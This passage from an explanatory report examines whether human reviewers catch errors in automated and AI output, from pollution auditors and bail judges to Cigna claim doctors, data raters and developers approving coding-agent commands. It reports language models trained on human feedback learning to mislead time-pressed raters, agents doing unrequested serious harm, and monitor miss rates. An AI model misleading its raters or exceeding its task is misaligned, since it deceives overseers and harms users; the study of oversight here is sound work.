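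Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire someone else if it disliked the report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the readings they reported.

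The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers', evidently because auditors who invented readings chose ones that would pass without attracting attention.

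Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different audit system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-check a fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

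Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't simply reflect better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. For soot and dust, 39% of auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

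The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Extreme readings at a few plants under the old system account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped. Plants had reason to fear a truthful report, because about one in ten had lost a utility connection, such as electricity, on the regulator's orders in the year before the study.

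### Why the package hides its active ingredient

The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and re-checked their work. Comparing it with the old system measures the combined effect of these three changes, so it cannot show whether one change produced nearly all of the effect or whether each would have failed without the others. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

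Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have taken the higher fee and still accepted bribes. If it had only added re-checks, auditors known for leniency would still have won customers. If it had only assigned auditors at random, they could not have afforded to measure properly at the old fee.

Accuracy pay began a year after the new system started, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. During that first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell, probably because plants were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend, with no similar change under the old system. But the researchers had also just shown the auditors how the accuracy formula applied to their first-year readings, so the auditors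 may have responded to that feedback as well as to the money.

Near the end of the study, engineers began making re-check visits to plants under the old system too, without telling auditors in advance. Auditors who had recently had such a visit became more accurate at those plants. The penalty for a false report had not changed, but auditors presumably realised that someone might check them there as well, so a false report seemed more likely to be traced.

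The experiment tested honesty at least as much as attention. The auditors knew, or could easily have found out, that their figures were false, while a claims reviewer may approve a wrong denial in good faith. But like the auditors, she depends on a company that gains from her errors, since the insurer that sets her targets also keeps the money when she wrongly approves a denial. Proposals for independent audits of AI systems are meant to remove a similar dependence. The re-checks would be harder to copy at an insurer than in Gujarat, where a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney, because two doctors may disagree about whether a patient needed a scan.

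### Tennis officials whose errors appeared on a screen

Tennis officials have a moment to judge whether a ball landed in or out. In March 2006, professional tournaments began to let players challenge these calls. When a player did, a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed the landing point on a large stadium screen, and a wrong call was overturned in front of the crowd. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 millimetres.

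Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how Hawk-Eye review affected officials' initial calls. Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure errors in 109 matches without review and 589 with it. The table covers balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line.

| Errors per 100 close calls | Without review | With review |
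|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, official called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball was in, official called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All errors in initial calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Errors remaining after challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the matches, the total error rate in initial calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that chance could easily produce. The kinds of errors officials made on the closest balls changed much more clearly. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" 8.6 percentage points more often, up from about 25%. When it landed up to 20 millimetres inside, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 points less often.

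Officials face more trouble when Hawk-Eye overturns an "out" call than when it overturns an "in" call. If a ball called in was actually out, the challenger normally wins the point and play moves on. But a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the umpire must judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, then award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that decision too. An official who is unsure can avoid this dispute by calling the ball in.

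Officials leaned towards calling doubtful balls in, even though challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. An official who cared only about avoiding a reversal should have called more doubtful balls out. By a rough calculation, leaning towards "in" makes sense if a reversed "out" call is more than about 1.6 times as bad for the official as a reversed "in" call. Officials' behaviour within matches fits this, because after a reversal they became less likely to repeat the same error, and the shift was larger after a mistaken "out" call.

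Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and nearly all the matches without review were played earlier. Almog and colleagues found a smaller shift in the same direction when they compared only tournaments that appeared in both groups, but it could have arisen by chance. A leading official from the period told them that nobody had instructed crews to call more balls in. The data don't identify individual officials, so some of the shift could come from changes in who officiated.

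Public exposure may have improved accuracy where officials had time to take extra care. Shots other than serves average about 83 kilometres an hour, and the error rate on those landing within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 2.3 percentage points, although the evidence is borderline. Serves average 150 kilometres an hour, and the error rate on those landing within 20 millimetres of the line was 7.3 percentage points higher with review than without it. Trying harder may not help an official see where such a fast, close serve landed, but she can still choose which kind of error to risk.

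Fewer errors can also do more harm if the remaining ones are worse. Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' change in behaviour reduced the value of the review system if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. The difference is probably not that large in tennis, but it can be for an insurer's two kinds of error. If the insurer fines its reviewers for wrong payments and rarely hears about wrong denials, a reviewer who is unsure will deny the claim, whatever the AI recommended. More patients could then go without treatment even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

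### Bail judges who could point to a recommendation

A final reviewer can also reduce her risk by agreeing with the AI, if people will then blame her less for a mistake. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) looked for this effect among Kentucky judges who decided whether people had to post money bail after an arrest.

A court officer would phone the judge, describe the case and get a decision within minutes. From March 2011, officers used a fixed checklist to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit another offence, and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override this recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

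The public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. She has less to fear from jailing someone who would have behaved well, because nobody can prove that he would have. The recommendation lets her answer public anger by saying that she followed the policy the legislature had set.

A recommendation might also change decisions by giving judges new information about a defendant's risk. Albright separates these explanations by using the few months when judges could hear the risk level but the law recommended nothing. The checklist worked the same way before and after the recommendations began in June 2011. A judge who already knows a defendant's risk level learns nothing more about that risk from a recommendation based on it. Yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk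 defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

Some of the increase could instead have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. Officers could leave it out before the law, but afterwards judges had to consider it.

To estimate how often judges heard the risk label before the law, Albright compared defendants just above and below the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The low-risk label raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label had the same effect whenever a judge heard it, judges heard it in about 80% of cases before the law.

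The label and the recommendation both change at the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the law, the gap between defendants on either side in the rate of avoiding money bail grew by 6.2 percentage points, from 6.5 to 12.7. Judges newly hearing the label could account for at most 1.6 of those points. That leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, a rise of about 30% to 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the boundary who avoided money bail.

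Albright also looked at people with minor charges and no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. Their chance of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, but weaker evidence that judges followed it to avoid blame. They might have followed it out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, some New York judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), an earlier version, attributed the effect to "reputational cover". In a more recent abstract, Albright writes only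 that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

Elections also test whether public anger matters to judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial changed little, so the shift had little apparent benefit to public safety. But detention is also the safer choice for a judge who fears looking lenient, so the result does not show whether judges wanted the protection of having followed the algorithm or simply wanted to appear tough.

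Mock-jury studies of doctors who use AI test more directly whether following a machine's advice reduces blame. If it does, whoever chooses the AI's recommendations can steer reviewers without giving them new facts. Kentucky's law recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32%. The state could have matched the judges' existing practice by setting the cutoff at a risk score of 4 instead of 14, without changing the predictions. An insurer could likewise set its AI to recommend denial whenever a claim is doubtful, and a reviewer who feels safer agreeing with the AI would then deny more claims.

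### How much professionals check and which error they risk

Military doctors checked more when they had more at stake, and so, probably, did Gujarat's auditors, who had to take real measurements to earn the higher rates. The British results on signatures also suggest that higher stakes increase checking, but the American ones do not. Extra checking did the most good in Gujarat, where engineers established the true readings and the auditors' pay began to depend on them.

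The tennis officials and the judges could do little extra checking, because an official sees the ball land once and a judge has a few minutes on the phone. Their decisions shifted toward the option that seemed likely to cause them less trouble. A claims reviewer could open the file when the answer is easy to find, and otherwise choose the error that is safer for the reviewer. An insurer that introduces a penalty should therefore count wrong denials and wrong payments separately.

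## What reviewers do in deployed AI systems

Besides experiments and changes in sanctions, the evidence includes time logs, approval rates, appeals and court orders from the daily work of people who review software output. Nobody assigned these reviewers' stakes at random, and some of the figures come from companies with an interest in the result. But the reviewers handle real cases, in which missed errors cause real harm.

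### Insurance doctors who sign denials

The invented claims reviewer closely resembles the doctors who review claims at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum on how Cigna's doctors did this using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

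PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI model. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis, and software compared claims with the list. When a claim didn't match, the software sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace.

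The system saved money largely because its reviews were fast. A conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save an estimated $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A careful review costing $200 would have exceeded that saving.

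The doctors also had little personal reason to slow down. They received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and ProPublica describes no penalty for a wrong denial. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined. Even an appeal might not reach the doctor who signed the denial. When Nick van Terheyden, a physician, contested the denial of his own $350 blood test, a different Cigna doctor upheld it. An outside reviewer ruled that the test had been necessary seven months after he had it.

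Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was created to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. In another filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

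Part of this dispute is about what the doctor was supposed to check. A glance may be enough to confirm that a diagnosis code is missing from a list, but the software has already established that. Deciding whether a patient needed a blood test requires the medical file. The reporting and filings are evidence that doctors did very little checking, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and so how many errors the doctors missed.

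The courts have not settled the matter either. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed in March 2025. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not shown that their plans covered the tests. Some of them can still argue that Cigna broke its duty to act in its members' interests and violated a California law that reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed professionals. In August 2026, the two sides asked for slightly later deadlines in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue as a class. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

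Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer uses AI to judge medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgement. A doctor who signs a denial after one second could still appear to comply unless a regulator asks for the time log.

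### Public caseworkers who receive a score

Government offices use algorithms to score people who seek help or may be in danger, and a caseworker or police officer then decides what to do. Agencies sometimes publish how often staff depart from the score. The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green collected much of the early evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it.

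Some recorded override rates are very low. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic score 95% of the time.

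Other officials override much more. Albright's figures for Kentucky imply that judges still set money bail for roughly half of the defendants for whom the new law recommended release without it. The judges could easily overrule the recommendation, but Polish clerks had less freedom in practice. They were reportedly short of time and worried that their supervisors would penalize them for changing a profile. This is a sanction asymmetry, because they did not have the same worry about leaving a wrong profile unchanged.

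Like any agreement rate, these figures mean little without the algorithm's error rate. Clerks changed 0.58% of the Polish profiles, so they could have caught every error if 0.5% of the profiles were wrong, but missed nearly all of them if 20% were. Nobody had a record of the correct profiles to check against, and a jobseeker who received too little help might never have known that a different profile would have brought more.

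Workers on the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether a report needs investigation. For a time, the software calculated some inputs wrongly and displayed scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

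The hotline workers got no bonus for catching a bad score, but judging the report was already their job. They had also heard the caller and could look at the family's records, which gave them information independent of the score. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of denials had little beyond the codes that the software had already compared. The Allegheny result therefore suggests that reviewers can catch some errors without a special incentive if they encounter the evidence in their ordinary work. The workers still followed some wrong scores, and the comparison cannot identify cases where a correctly calculated score misjudged the danger to a child.

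### People who label data and rate AI answers

Developers pay large numbers of people to label examples, write sample answers and choose the better of two AI outputs. Unlike the claims reviewer, these raters have no customer waiting for each decision. Their decisions take effect when the developer trains or tests a model on them. Any harm from a wrong label falls on people the rater will never meet, and by then nobody is likely to trace it to one rater. Raters usually earn a fee per item or per hour, and their main personal risk is losing access to the work after failing hidden test questions, a form of seeded error.

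Label errors come to light when somebody audits the data. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets that researchers had relied on for years, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. These figures can't be applied to people who judge AI answers, because the labels mostly describe photographs, drawings and texts, while even careful raters often disagree about which AI answer is better.

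Some workers pass off AI output as their own. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 online workers to shorten summaries of medical papers, then looked for signs of AI use in the text and the workers' keystrokes. They estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The customer was paying for human judgement, but the workers earned the same fee whether they did the task themselves or used a chatbot. In a later experiment, the researchers roughly halved such use by asking workers not to use a model and making it more laborious to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste. The extra work made cheating less attractive by reducing the time it saved, without changing the penalty.

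Careless labels can damage the model trained on them. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler deliberately corrupted some of the preferences used to train language models. They found that raising the share of wrong preferences by ten percentage points could lower the rate at which the trained model's answers beat a baseline's by 30 percentage points.

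A large enough sample can partly cancel out raters' random mistakes. Mistakes that raters share are worse, because the model can learn to exploit them. If raters who are short of time tend to approve answers that sound confident, training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues observed this kind of effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human feedback, their models became better at convincing people who had only a few minutes per answer, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. Unchecked ratings can make the next reviewer's job harder, because the errors that remain have already persuaded someone.

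### Developers who approve an AI agent's actions

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on a computer, and those commands can delete files or publish confidential data. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August of that year, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

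Users can approve 97% of commands without being careless, because most commands are harmless. If fewer than 3% are dangerous, users reject more commands than they need to. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, although some of those plans may have been sound ones that the user simply wanted to adjust. Reading a plan is more worthwhile than reading the fiftieth command of the day, because plans describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to build, plans probably need changing far more often than commands do, and approving a bad plan may waste an afternoon of the user's time.

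Anthropic's better evidence comes from a test with seeded errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated checker, an AI classifier that examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%).

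Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more earlier prompts, the rate was about 5%. This fits the idea that attention wears out, since the testers' stake didn't change during the session. But careless testers may click through prompts faster and so reach the fiftieth more often, which could account for some of the decline.

The experiment probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that permission prompts were the subject, and the code they could have damaged was not theirs. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the command. But an early catch rate of 17% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

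According to the published totals, the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so combining the two checks would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too, so the two checks were no more independent than those in the circuit-board experiment.

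Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants customers to let it run longer without interruption, so it benefits if manual approval looks bad. Its earlier post is more cautious about the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 risky actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions inside the company. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

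It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had set up rules to allow certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. But the experienced users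 also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which suggests that automatic approval is not just neglect. It is unknown whether they catch more errors this way, because an interruption may be a correction or a change of mind.

### Amazon's doubts about repeated approvals

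Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, made a similar argument to the technology site The Register in June 2026. According to The Next Web, he said that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day and stop responding after weeks of false ones. He offered no measurements, but Anthropic's figures for long sessions are consistent with his description.

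Brandwine's alternative is to hold a person responsible for an agent without asking that person to approve each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. This raises the tracing probability in the checking condition and moves the person's effort to an earlier stage, when they decide what the agent may do. It should work best for obvious failures such as outages, because a subtly wrong calculation can sit in a database for months before anyone has a reason to open the log.

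Amazon's own practice is more mixed than these remarks suggest. In March 2026, after a series of outages, the company decided to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes to its retail systems (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that, according to Amazon, only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The sign-off rule is compatible with the earlier remarks because a senior engineer who reads a finished change makes far fewer decisions than someone who approves each command, and sees more of the context.

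Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer human checks. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that customers can run many more agents on Amazon's cloud if nobody has to approve each action. In December 2026, the company launched Greenlight, a product that uses automated reasoning to keep agents within set rules. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, argued when introducing it that small error rates add up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (Garman said 35%).

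By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would raise the chance of a clean run from 37% to only about 42%. A checker that caught 89% would raise it to about 90%. Real errors are probably less uniform than this calculation assumes, and many are harmless or easy to undo, but a reviewer who misses most errors would still give little protection over a thousand checks.

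### Lawyers who sign for invented citations

Lawyers, by contrast, are personally responsible for the court filings they sign. AI tools sometimes invent court decisions that support a lawyer's argument, and judges have punished lawyers who submitted them. If a personal stake were enough to make people check, lawyers should now rarely miss these invented decisions.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. The database had 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). It grew by about five cases a day between June and October.

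Penalties vary widely:

- One US judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).
- Another lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally, while the court spared his firm. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, notes that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.
- A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator in Ontario. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.
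- A federal judge in New York ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

The last two sums made the news because they were unusually large. A smaller fine may cost a lawyer less than checking would. Suppose one AI-drafted brief in ten contains an invented case, looking up every citation would certainly expose it, and half of the briefs filed with one lead to a $2,500 fine. Looking up the citations saves the lawyer an average of $125 in fines per brief, which may be less than an hour of that lawyer's time is worth. The fine is only part of the loss, however. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such an error, though some still win because they were right about the law.

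Sanctions may be working even though the count of filings with invented citations is growing. Measuring their effect would require knowing the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contain an invented case. The next year they file 400,000, and the threat of sanctions has cut the share to 0.5%. The number of bad briefs still doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000.

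The number of cases in Charlotin's database also depends on how hard people look for them. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to search for, and Charlotin offers software that checks references. Better detection adds cases even if lawyers make no more errors than before. The database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't attempt to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found.

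In October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford analysed the US cases in the database and found that most involved people representing themselves (quoted in Willison, 2025). A court can fine these people or dismiss their case, but they have no law licence to lose. They may also lack the training to notice a suspicious citation, or access to a legal database to check it. Any study of deterrence would have to separate them from the lawyers.

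The cases show that lawyers with a personal stake and professional training still miss errors. They also suggest that lawyers may check whatever is easiest for others to trace. According to Brinsa, when the chairman of the AI subcommittee learned that some quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases, which were real. An opponent can find an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real one to see that the lawyer misdescribed it. If sanctions fall mainly on invented cases, lawyers could learn to confirm that each case exists without checking what it says.

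AI tools for lawyers still leave room for both kinds of error. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures describe older versions of the tools. A lawyer should expect errors at such rates, so failing to check is harder to explain than it would be with an AI that is wrong once in a thousand answers.

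### The five settings compared

| Who reviews | What a miss costs them | How misses come to light | What is known of their checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors who sign denials | No known penalty; monthly scorecards count cases cleared | Patients appeal; Cigna expected appeals from 5% | 1.2 seconds per case, which Cigna disputes; error rate unknown |
| Public caseworkers and police who receive scores | Seldom documented; Polish clerks worried about changing a result | Rarely, and some outcomes can never be observed | Overrides of 0.58% in Poland and 5% in Spain; Allegheny workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones |
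| People who label or rate data for AI | Possible loss of work after failing hidden tests | Somebody audits the labels | At least 3.3% of labels wrong in ten test sets; a third or more of workers used AI in one writing task |
| Developers who approve agents' actions | Damage to their own project; almost nothing for hired testers | Quickly if something breaks, perhaps never if data leak | Users approve 97% of prompts; testers caught 13.6% of seeded dangerous commands |
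| Lawyers who sign filings | Fines, costs and lost reputation | Opponents or judges look up citations; the share found is unknown | 2,184 court cases, including many people without lawyers; no error rate |

The table cannot show whether reviewers check more when they have more to lose. The lawyers have the most to lose and the longest public record of missed errors, but that record is long partly because opposing lawyers are paid to read what they file. Cigna's record might look much worse than the lawyers' if each of its denials had gone to a lawyer with a reason to challenge it.

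Reviewers' workloads also differ enormously. The busiest Cigna doctor signed about 60,000 denials a month, while a lawyer may sign a few briefs. At five minutes per claim, reading 60,000 files would take 5,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750, so no bonus or fine could have made that doctor read them all. Time targets have a similar effect even when the work is possible. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, said that people rewarded for getting through a process quickly will probably defer to the AI.

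Reviewers' skills and powers also vary. An Allegheny hotline worker had spoken to the caller and could depart from the score, sometimes with a supervisor's approval. A Polish clerk could change a profile but worried about the consequences. An online worker comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject may be free to choose either but unable to tell which is right. The same bonus would affect these three reviewers very differently.

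People inside these organisations also disagree about the main cause. Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27% and a lack of skills with 21%. These figures reflect opinions, and an observer would find it hard to tell automation bias from weak incentives.

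Undetected errors distort every comparison. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people are bad at finding a one-in-a-million error, and an organisation that waits for complaints may not find it either. Only the seeded commands, the recalculated Allegheny scores and the audited labels had correct answers that did not depend on complaints. In Allegheny, reviewers had independent evidence from their own work and caught some of the errors. Anthropic's testers saw one command after another in a project that was not theirs and approved six out of seven dangerous ones.

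## Whom juries and the law hold responsible for a missed error

Kentucky's judges may have followed the bail recommendations because they expected less blame for agreeing with them. Researchers have tested whether agreeing with a machine reduces blame by asking members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against doctors who used AI. American juries decide many of the malpractice cases that go to trial, so their attitudes affect what a doctor stands to lose from a missed error. Legislators, by contrast, have mostly placed duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems.

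### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four stories, in which an AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard drug dose and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

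When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives nonstandard care, so the first comparison doesn't separate blame for rejecting the AI's advice from blame for the care itself. If giving standard care and following the AI each reduce blame, a doctor who accepts standard advice benefits from both, and one who rejects it benefits from neither. A doctor who receives nonstandard advice can do only one or the other. Rejecting nonstandard advice brought no advantage, so following the AI seems to have protected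 doctors at least as well as giving standard care did.

Some legal scholars expected the law to be less forgiving. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they argued that the "safest" way for a doctor to use AI is to confirm existing decisions, because the law protects doctors who follow the standard of care. A doctor who followed that advice would ignore the AI whenever it suggested something unusual, even if it was right. The participants' judgements give doctors less reason to ignore such suggestions.

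### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a situation closer to final review. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The abnormality was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and lung cancer in the other. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about the AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

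| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
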